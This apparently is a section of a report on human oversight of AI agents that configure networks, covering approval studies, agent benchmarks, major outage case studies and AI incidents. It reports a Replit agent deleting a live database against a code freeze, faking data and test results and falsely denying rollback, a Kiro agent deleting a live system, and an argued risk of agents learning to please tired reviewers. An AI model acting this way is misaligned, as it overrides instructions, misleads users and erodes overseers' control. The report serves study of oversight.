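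Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals rather than reflect greater vigilance. Someone who has switched prompts off can't use them to refuse an action, so interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent while it works. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to add a detail they forgot. And users who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to continue, so they may have differed from other beginners at the start.

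The rejected plans are more persuasive evidence that users review plans, because people who reject 39% of them are evidently reading many of them. A user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but deciding that also takes some thought.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, looked more closely at where developers direct their effort. They interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work:

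- Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- They then drafted a plan with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces that were easier to check.
- They rarely watched while it worked. Most relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.
- Afterwards they reviewed the result, which was the work they talked about most.

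This supports the more charitable interpretation. Developers thought carefully about limits and plans, and one had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely to itself. They could also skip live monitoring because most of their tasks were small. Some read every line of code meant for a larger system but let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The developers' reviews also relied on risky shortcuts. Many assumed the agent had done what its plan described. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed explanations for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to spot its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same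 mistake.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week. The interviews show which habits exist among keen users, but not how common those habits are.

How far checking plans can replace checking actions depends on where agents go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs, mostly attempts to answer research questions, back to the first error. The median first error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly failed, which favours early review. But only 13 of the errors arose while the task was being defined and 24 while an agent was choosing or revising its approach, compared with 34 while it was carrying out the work. Reviewing plans could therefore have caught at most 37 of the 95, and probably fewer, because some plans changed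 during the run.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person monitoring the run live might have noticed, but the developers interviewed did this kind of work least. An AI model classified the errors, and none of the tasks involved running a network, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

On balance, experienced users seem to direct their supervision better, but they also overestimate how much a good plan protects them. An engineer could approve a sensible plan to move a fifth of the traffic to the southern link and still miss the line in the edit that causes a route leak.

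### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Supervisors might also become worse at the job the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this happens as follows:

1. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people have to check its work while it is running.
2. To do that, they need sustained attention, knowledge of the task and a clear idea of what the agent is doing.
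3. Heavy use of agents gives people less practice at the task itself, and a stream of routine approvals encourages quick, habitual answers.
4. People therefore become less able to supervise as they come to rely on agents more.

The third step extends Bainbridge's argument from industrial plants to AI. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop through training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on those approvals teaches the agent to write more summaries like that. Supervisors then look even less closely, and this can happen without anyone intending it. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to overlook and produce more of those.

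An operator could create a similar loop without retraining the AI. If it treated a 97% approval rate as proof that the AI was ready to act alone, the engineers who reviewed the AI's proposals least carefully would contribute most to the case for giving it more autonomy.

The argument draws on research from many fields but includes no new experiment. The evidence for lost skill includes developers' accounts of their own difficulties and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows what happens to engineers who supervise agents for several years. The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem.

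They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people got considerably better at fixing hidden defects after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Users who approve prompts rarely get such feedback, so they have little chance to adapt.

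Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or can fix a person's opinion too early, and that no display cures the fatigue of a long session. They also say that nobody has yet demonstrated the well-aligned AI that is supposed to make human oversight unnecessary. Even an agent that shares all of its network operator's goals can mistake failing hardware for evening traffic.

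Some of their proposed remedies would also help distinguish carelessness from well-targeted supervision. An operator could insert known errors into the AI's proposals and count how many its engineers catch, or check whether they spend longer on complicated changes than on simple ones. If engineers approve 97% of proposals but catch the planted errors, the high approval rate is no cause for concern. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse such records to judge employees, and that people who know what is being measured may try to improve the number instead of the supervision.

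### What carries over to a control room

The percentages from Claude Code don't transfer to networks. A developer can turn off approval prompts with a couple of keystrokes, while a network operator can set permissions centrally and require a second engineer's approval. Developers also tend to work on a copy of the software, so they can often discard a mistake before it affects anyone. A network engineer who knows that an edit will affect customers within seconds has more reason to read it.

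People in both jobs face similar pressures, though. They see a long series of proposals that are mostly fine, and checking each one takes time now to prevent a harm that will probably not occur. They may also know little about the agent they supervise. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't know how that team had chosen the model. An engineer on a night shift could easily be in the same position with an AI whose limits were set by the planning department.

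Reviewing finished work, the form of supervision developers know best, can catch bad code before release but is much less useful on a live network. An operator has to rely more on limits and on reviewing changes before they take effect. TM Forum's levels are a poor guide to the quality of that review, since a network whose engineers approve every proposal within two seconds can have the same level as one whose engineers read each line.

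## Tests of AI agents that configure and repair networks

When engineers approve almost everything an agent proposes, the network is only about as safe as those proposals. In 2026, several research groups measured how good such proposals are by letting agents configure or repair networks with no real customers.

### How a test works

Researchers first build a network in software, either emulated or simulated. An emulated network runs router software on ordinary computers, so it accepts real commands and carries real packets. A simulated network only calculates where traffic would go, based on the configuration files. The researchers then give the agent a goal, and the agent reads and changes configurations over several rounds.

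*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent five possible actions: reading configurations, changing them, running diagnostic commands, waiting for the routers to react, and submitting its work. After at most 20 rounds, a program runs hidden tests of the network's behaviour, such as whether one router can reach an address and by which path. The tests check behaviour because many different configurations can achieve the same goal.

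### A command that the router accepted

One recorded run shows that a network can be misconfigured even when its routers accept every command. Four routers form a square. Core connects to Aria and Brick, which both connect to Eason. Core also serves several small networks. Traffic for network 1 must always enter Core from Brick's side, and network 3 must be reachable from Aria and Brick but not from Eason. The routers choose the path with the lowest distance and treat a destination at distance 16 as unreachable.

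The agent first made Core add 5 to the distance of network 1 in its announcements to Aria, so that Aria would use the longer route through Eason and Brick. Then, to cut Eason off from network 3, it made Core add 16 to that network's distance on the same link. Core accepted the command without an error, but the new rule replaced the first because both applied to the same link in the same direction. Aria went back to its direct link for network 1. It also lost its route to network 3, while Eason could still reach that network through Brick.

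The agent noticed the wrong routes when it checked Aria, Brick and Eason, but it found the cause only by reading Core's configuration, where the first rule was missing. It repaired the damage and passed every test in 19 rounds. An engineer looking at an approval prompt would have seen only a valid command for one router.

### How often agents succeed

NetConfArena has 96 tasks, each in five versions with different details such as names and addresses. Four models attempted all 480 versions with and without extended reasoning, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, for 3,840 recorded runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, passing every test in 85.2% of tasks without extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, did so in 4.6%. Extended reasoning helped the other three models but cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result to 73.8%. In that mode, it sometimes sent several actions at once,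 received an error and submitted without configuring anything.

Liu, Xie and colleagues found four typical failures:

- The agent didn't know the right method, and for example used one that belongs to a different routing protocol.
- It kept checking the network without making progress.
- It gave up after an error.
- It changed details that the task had fixed, such as replacing the addresses it was given with its own scheme.

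The last kind may be the hardest for a reviewer to catch, because the resulting configuration is consistent and looks reasonable.

Agents also differed in how well they judged whether they had finished. About 4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's submissions failed the tests when it ran without extended reasoning, compared with more than half of Qwen3-32B's when it ran with extended reasoning. An operator can't rely on an agent's report of success without knowing how often such reports are wrong.

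Success rates were much lower in *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026), where four models each made 75 runs across five tasks. GPT-5 did best, succeeding in 24% of its runs. Its success rate was 60% on a basic task with four routers, but only 13.3% at the intermediate level and 16.7% at the expert level. The tasks and rules differ from NetConfArena's, so the gap between 24% and 85% doesn't measure the difference between the models. With only five tasks, one unusually hard task can lower the average considerably.

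Twabi and colleagues also counted "meltdowns", which include repeating a command four times in a row and issuing three destructive commands within a span of five commands. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 38.7%, even though it completed the most tasks. Llama 3.3 had the lowest, 21.3%, largely because it stopped after an average of 3.6 rounds. An agent that keeps working longer has more time both to complete a task and to do damage. But the count also includes harmless behaviour, such as running ten diagnostic commands in a row, so these rates don't measure how often the agents caused harm.

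### Repairs that break something else

An agent can complete its task and still damage a service outside that task. Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that NetConfArena tests for unwanted effects only where the goal explicitly forbids them, so an agent could pass while causing a route leak.

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, measured this kind of damage directly. They started with simulated networks that worked and listed what each one did, for example that traffic from one router could reach a certain address. The lists averaged 12,700 requirements. The researchers then introduced between one and eight faults, asked a model for a repair, and checked the whole list again. They calculated two scores:

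fix score = restored ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

regression rate = newly broken ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

Suppose a fault breaks 100 requirements, and a repair restores 60 of them but breaks 10 others. The fix score is 60/110, or 55%, and the regression rate is 10/110, or 9%. A repair counts as a complete success only if it restores all the broken requirements without breaking any others.

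Nine models each answered 231 problems once, on networks of 20 to 754 routers. GPT-5.2 completely solved the most problems (25.5%), with an average fix score of 57.8% and a regression rate of 8.6%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, repaired less, with a fix score of 45.4%, but also did less damage, with a regression rate of 5.3%.

The size of an edit was a poor guide to its effects. The faults changed an average of 0.44% of configuration lines, but the worst one broke half the network's requirements. An engineer who reads short edits quickly and long ones carefully could easily miss the most dangerous change.

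A single answer gives a model no chance to correct itself. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same 231 problems with agents that could read files, edit a copy of the configuration and undo their edits. Some could also call a verifier, a program that calculates how traffic would flow under the edited configuration and lists which requirements it meets. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

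| Set-up | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Agent without the verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with the verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with the verifier and the full problem description from the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

The verifier cut the damage by more than two thirds, but the agent also repaired less, perhaps because the feedback made it more cautious. Giving the agent the full description more than offset the drop in repairs, but the same change made a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, worse on both damage and repair.

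Agents still caused some damage even with the verifier, although it showed them the same results that the researchers later used to score them. They called it only two or three times per task on average. The researchers took the verifier's list of requirements from a network they knew to be correct, and an operator would struggle to produce a list as good. One taken from last week's configuration would include any mistakes already in that configuration.

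### One model with different interfaces

These tests mostly compare models. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the model the same and varied the interface through which it changed an emulated network. The least restrictive interface let the agent type any command. The most restrictive had it fill in a structured request for a service, which other software carried out as a transaction, meaning an all-or-nothing change. The software turned the request into commands for all the routers involved, checked the result and undid the changes if something failed.

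| How the agent acts | Adding a new service | Adding a new service while faults disrupt the network | Changing a service already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw command line | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Configuration commands only, with a way to undo changes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 4 | – |
| The same, plus a list of forbidden commands | 11 of 20 | 1 of 4 | – |
| Structured request with a checked transaction | – | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

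The last column gives the clearest comparison, for a task that required five changes to the network of a customer with 25 sites. With the raw command line, the agent set up about 85% of the required connections every time but ran out of steps before finishing. It finished in three steps when it used structured requests.

The difference between 0 of 6 and 6 of 6 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it comes from one task and one model. The interfaces also differed in several ways, so the pilot can't show whether the structured format, the transaction or something else caused the difference. Part of the explanation is that engineers had already done the difficult work when they wrote and tested the software behind the structured request.

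### Whether the danger lies in the model or its access

The pilot shows that a restricted interface made the agent more reliable. It doesn't show that the interface made the agent safer, because none of the 88 runs damaged another customer's service, even when the agent could type any command. Bracciale and colleagues explain the lack of damage in two ways. When the agents couldn't finish a task, they abandoned it without corrupting anything else. The network also kept each customer's routes in separate tables, so a mistake in one couldn't spread to another.

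In that network, the separation between customers limited what the agent could affect, whichever interface it used. Backbone routing policy doesn't have this protection. Many customers share the policy on the northern link, so one bad edit can affect them all. Next, the researchers plan to study services that share settings this way.

The choice of model also affects the risk. Protogeros and colleagues gave every model they tested the same access. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro had similar fix scores (44.2% and 47.2%), but Gemini's regression rate was about four times as high (13.9% against 3.5%). Broadly, the model affects how often an agent makes mistakes, and the agent's access determines how much each mistake can break. A good interface can prevent some mistakes and limit what the agent can reach.

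A restricted interface, however, lets an agent request only the kinds of change that the designers anticipated, and an unusual outage may need a different one. The operator must then either give the agent a raw command line during an emergency or have an engineer make the repair by hand. Bainbridge expected people to be badly prepared for rare, difficult cases like this.

### Average success and rare disasters

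Bracciale and colleagues record separately whether each run succeeded and whether it harmed anything else, because a success rate doesn't show how much damage the failures cause. For example, one agent might complete 99 of 100 tasks but cut off a city in the other, while a second completes 80 and fails harmlessly in the other 20. Most operators would prefer the second agent, despite its lower success rate.

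They suggest that an agent fit for a live network should damage other services in only about one run in 100,000. Their pilot was far too small to test this. Even pooled, 88 runs without damage are compatible with a true damage rate of about 3%. At the earlier example's 600 changes an hour, even an error as rare as one in 100,000 would occur about once a week.

Average regression rates similarly obscure the worst cases. A rate of 1.3% could come from minor damage in many repairs or severe damage in a few, and the difference would matter a great deal to an operator.

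A single success is also weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. In NetConfArena, differences between versions of the same task accounted for a median of 57% of the variation in scores. An agent that correctly moved traffic off the northern link might therefore fail to make the equivalent change on the southern link.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the test networks are small. The one in ANI-Gamut has about 25 devices and ten kinds of service, whereas ANI-Gamut estimates that a large production network has up to about 100 kinds of service and up to a million configuration items. Protogeros and colleagues also tested models on much larger networks, and the models performed worse as the networks grew. However, they calculated only where traffic would go, so their results don't cover congestion.

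Most tests also judge the network only after the agent has finished. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, argues that finding a correct configuration is easier than introducing it without a temporary disruption. Twabi and colleagues describe a case where loading a correct configuration a second time briefly stops a router from sending hello messages to its neighbours, which can interrupt their connection. A check of the final state would miss this. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) judges each action instead, using 31,480 recorded rounds, though its network has only one router and no backup paths.

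The tests use faults that researchers thought of in advance. Protogeros and colleagues combined 27 known types, which is a good way to test common mistakes but can't show how an agent would handle a fault nobody has seen before. The agents also usually receive an accurate description of the problem. In *FaulT-Bench* (2026), however, some fault reports describe a problem that doesn't exist, identify a working device as faulty or give the wrong cause.

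None of the four main tests includes an attacker, such as someone who plants false instructions in a log that the agent reads. None has several agents changing the same network at once, although changes that are harmless separately could together use up a link's capacity. ANI-Gamut's design allows for another program that changes shared settings during a task, but the only problems introduced in the pilot were lost packets and isolated devices.

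The newest model named in these tests is DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. Current agents would probably complete more of the tasks, but it is less certain that they would also do less damage, since GPT-5.2 broke more than GPT-5.1.

### Agents on real networks

Published results from real networks mostly concern AI that advises people or works within narrow limits. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) studied ShowNet, a network of about 700 devices that engineers build each year for an exhibition in Japan. An outage would affect the exhibitors and visitors who rely on it for internet access.

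For two weeks in 2025, 105 engineers used an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that could look up design documents and run commands on the equipment. They scored only 389 of its 4,007 answers and rated 68.1% of those as helpful, but they may have been more likely to score especially good or bad answers. The assistant's commands ran without syntax errors 85.1% of the time, but the run on Core shows that this is a poor guide to their effects. The researchers had blocked the assistant from changing configurations because a faulty change could have disrupted the network.

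Large companies seem to be similarly cautious. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reviewed systems built around language models in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026). They found that the model generally proposes a change, while separate software and approval procedures control whether it takes effect. For example, Meta's Confucius passes the model's output through validated intermediate steps before anything reaches a router, according to Bracciale and colleagues.

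Some systems do act without approval, but on much narrower tasks. *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the telecom software company AsiaInfo that adjusts how a mobile mast encodes its signal, making each decision in less than 10 milliseconds. The paper reports 4% higher download throughput than a conventional method and, for traffic that needs high reliability, 85% fewer failed data blocks. Small specialised models make the rapid adjustments and fixed rules enforce the limits, while a language model only translates people's instructions into new priorities. Because the agent chooses from a fixed set of encodings, it could do much less damage than an agent with access to a backbone router's command line.

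## Case reports of operators who lost control of their networks

When a real network fails, engineers can lose the screens, logins and phones they need to repair it. Tests on emulated networks don't reproduce this, but several companies have experienced it and left detailed accounts. The most useful accounts cover failures at the Canadian telecom company Rogers in 2022, at Facebook in 2021, on the North American power grid in 2003 and at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in 2025.

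People and conventional software caused these failures, and no AI agent ran any of the networks, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an AI would make such mistakes. But they show what people could still see and do after a network failed, and an engineer supervising an AI would depend on similar equipment.

### Rogers, July 2022: a dangerous change with a low risk rating

At 4:43 a.m. on July 8, 2022, Rogers staff deleted a filter from the configuration of a router. The company's core gateways began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 its core routers had stopped handling traffic. More than 12 million customers across Canada, including the company behind the widely used payment service Interac e-Transfer, lost mobile, home internet or business service. Rogers restored service gradually over the next 26 hours.

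The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator. Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. Distribution routers around the core held the full list of internet routes learned through BGP, and a filter controlled which of those routes they passed to the core routers. Staff deleted the filter to tidy up the configuration files, and the distribution routers then sent the core routers far more routes than they could process. The core routers ran out of memory and crashed. A limit on how many routes they would accept could have prevented the failure, but Rogers hadn't set one.

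The upgrade had seven phases, and the deletion was part of the sixth. Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each change, and it lowered the rating if earlier changes had succeeded. It rated the first change "High" and later ones "Medium". By the sixth phase, with no problems so far, the rating had fallen to "Low". Staff therefore didn't have to examine the change more closely, get approval from more senior people or test it in a laboratory. A separate audit of the change also missed the mistake.

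According to Xona Partners, industry practice is to treat any such change to routing policy as high risk and test it before it goes live. The algorithm wrongly treated the phases as repetitions of one task. Five successful phases were good evidence that staff could carry out those five sets of changes, but they gave almost no indication of how the core routers would behave without the filter.

The algorithm, which wasn't an AI system, only determined how much human attention the change would get. An operator makes a similar decision when it lets an AI skip approvals after a run of good results. If an AI had moved traffic between the northern and southern links 500 times without trouble, a similar algorithm might give a low risk rating to the AI's first edit of the routes the northern router announces.

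A laboratory test might not have caught the problem either. Xona Partners notes that the usefulness of such tests depends on how much they cover and how closely they resemble the real network. If the test routers had held a few hundred routes instead of a full internet table, the test core might have kept working after the deletion.

### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers had a management network, but it relied on the core network that had just failed. Employees working remotely couldn't reach the routers, and the network operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and Rogers had to send people to other sites to work on the equipment.

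They also struggled to talk to one another because most used Rogers phones and Rogers home internet. Rogers obtained SIM cards from competing networks but did not send them to its remote sites until about five hours after the deletion. An hour and 17 minutes into the outage, the chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two rival companies about possible cyberattacks.

Rogers engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. At first they didn't have the error logs from the failed routers. Rogers had made only a handful of changes that night, but two of them looked like possible causes, so the engineers had trouble knowing which to reverse. They also initially concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms were, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them.

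Rogers hadn't set up automatic rollback on a timer. Xona Partners couldn't tell whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. The timer wouldn't have helped if the engineer had confirmed the deletion before losing access, and restoring the filter might not by itself have brought core routers that had already crashed back up.

The delay mattered most for emergency calls, because a large proportion of customers couldn't reach 9-1-1. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed attached to its network, which couldn't connect their calls, instead of switching to a competitor's. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones did switch by themselves. Rogers took nearly four hours to notify the companies that deliver 9-1-1 calls. It said this was because its operations centre had no connection. It never told customers about workarounds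 such as removing the SIM card.

Since then, Rogers has limited the number of routes its core routers accept, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. It has also replaced the rating algorithm with one that would have rated the deletion as high risk. Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory overall, but cautioned that the new algorithm is complex and that its effectiveness can be judged only in use.

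The review found no design flaw in the core network itself. Many large operators combine mobile and fixed-line traffic in the same way to save money. Rogers also had redundant equipment, but it didn't help because the same flood of routes reached all the core routers at once.

### Facebook, October 2021: a faulty check and a locked door

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram were offline for most of the working day, Eastern time. Facebook (2021) traces the outage to a command issued during routine maintenance to assess how much capacity was available on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

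A second automatic system then made things worse while working as designed. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of these sites can't reach the data centres, it treats its own connection as faulty and withdraws the BGP announcements that direct traffic to it. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because the others can take over. But with the backbone down, every site withdrew its announcements, and the rest of the internet could no longer find any of them.

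Many of the engineers' diagnostic tools also stopped working because they needed DNS. Both the normal connection to the data centres and the out-of-band access were down. Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band access failed, which is the detail other operators would most need to know. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The company considers the slower recovery acceptable in exchange for better protection against intruders on ordinary days.

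Turning everything back on at once could have caused new crashes or damaged electrical systems, because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres. Facebook restored traffic gradually, and it was well prepared to do so because it had long run drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, although none had simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

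Outside experts mostly blamed the design rather than the bug. In *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the security researcher Fred Cohen argues that "no single act should have this level of consequence", because every tool has bugs. An automated checker that reviews an AI's commands can have bugs too. Even if it blocks nearly all dangerous commands, an operator still has to limit the damage one missed command can do.

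### The 2003 blackout: operators who didn't know they were blind

At Rogers and Facebook, everyone knew within minutes that something was badly wrong. The control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had no such warning on August 14, 2003. Its alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. without alerting anyone to the failure, according to the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated.

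Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines touched trees and shut off without triggering an alarm. The operators took the silence to mean that the system was healthy, and they tended to trust their own equipment over people outside the company who phoned to report trouble. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the servers that had failed, but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

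Soon after 4:05, the failures spread too quickly for anyone to stop them, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The task force concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout. After the alarms failed, operators had almost two hours to take this step, which would probably have worked, but for most of that time they didn't know it was needed.

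A network engineer who checks on an AI only when an alarm sounds could make the same mistake. A regular test alarm would show whether the alarm system still works. The phone calls also suggest that engineers should decide in advance which outside reports they will believe over their own screens.

### AWS, October 2025: automation that could not repair its own mistake

AWS rents computing and storage to other companies. Just before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and disruption continued for about 14 and a half hours.

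AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an unusually exact account of the fault, which lay in the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the machines each address should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. That night, they collided:

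1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor, clearing away old plans, deleted the one that was now in use.

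This left DynamoDB's address record empty and the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The fault could occur only with at least two of the three copies, which were there to make the service more reliable.

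Engineers identified the DNS record as the source within 50 minutes and restored it after about two and a half hours. This was much faster than at Rogers, probably in part because they could still inspect the systems involved, though they also had to repair some of their internal tools.

The disruption continued after the record was restored. The system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that renewals timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers made several attempts to fix it before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from service because network settings for new servers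 were arriving late. Engineers solved that by switching off the automatic removal.

Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It could disable them because it had people who understood the records and another way to manage them. An operator that had let an AI handle all its routing for several years might find it much harder to switch the AI off, even with a working off-switch.

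### AI agents that damaged live systems

Public reports of AI agents damaging live systems mostly concern software and databases, not the routers that carry a network's traffic. In the best-known case, from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using an agent from the company Replit to build an application. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when no changes are supposed to be made, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It also reportedly produced fake data and false test results.

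Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, and that he recovered the data manually. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. A user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Missing alarms misled FirstEnergy's operators, whereas Lemkin received a specific, false statement about how to recover.

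Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation limits what the agent can reach, whereas the code freeze was only an instruction.

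Amazon and its critics disagree about an interruption at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the result was a 13-hour outage. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

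Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told reporters that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service.

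Both sides accept that the interruption happened, that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer's role carried broader permissions than it should have. They disagree about whether the tool or the permissions caused it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system. But while the permissions made the deletion possible, they don't explain why Kiro, if the Financial Times is right, chose to delete and rebuild a system that customers were using.

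Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which The Decoder reports had not been required before. If the reviewer sees the specific change as well as the request for access, this moves such work back towards supervised operation. Peer review would also be a reasonable response to careless engineers, so it doesn't settle the argument about AI.

In both cases, people could still stop the agents and repair the systems, and the damage stayed within one customer's application and one reporting service, so neither was a full loss of control. The cases do show that people already give agents permission to make destructive changes to live systems, sometimes because nobody has checked what a login allows.

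### The November 2026 outages and the rush to blame AI

In November 2026, a run of failures at large American organisations led many people to suspect AI. The published explanations point elsewhere:

| Date | Organisation | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | A software bug, rerouted traffic and reduced capacity combined to overload servers |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New network equipment flooded an old network with messages |
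| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An unspecified internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Temporary degradation during scheduled maintenance |

Most of these explanations appear in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Microsoft also said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17*.

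The FAA's failure did the most visible harm, halting nearly all departing flights in the United States for about five hours and disrupting more than 18,000 flights over three days. People quickly speculated that the agency's new AI tools for air traffic control were responsible, as Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* describes. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the tool, called SMART, had played no role.

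On December 1, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a more ordinary explanation, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. He tried again on November 13, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly, and eventually "forced it through". The router then flooded the network through a backup copper line with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on both primary and backup lines. Enough of the system kept working for about 3,500 aircraft already in the air to land safely.

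The companies involved dispute parts of this account. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, says the device worked as configured and wasn't a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. On December 2, Duffy asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network, as Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports. The details may change, but no party blames an AI agent.

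Rogers applied less scrutiny after earlier successes, and in Arkansas even an earlier failure at the same site apparently didn't prompt enough. Both mistakes can happen without AI, but an AI agent that retries a failed change until the router accepts it could very easily make the Arkansas one.

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many systems at once, straining those that weren't built for so much change. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, attributes the trouble at the NSA and at banks to rapid patching of flaws that AI had discovered. JPMorgan itself mentioned only a software bug, so that link is uncertain. If the link is real, AI can increase the number of changes even to a network that it has no permission to change.

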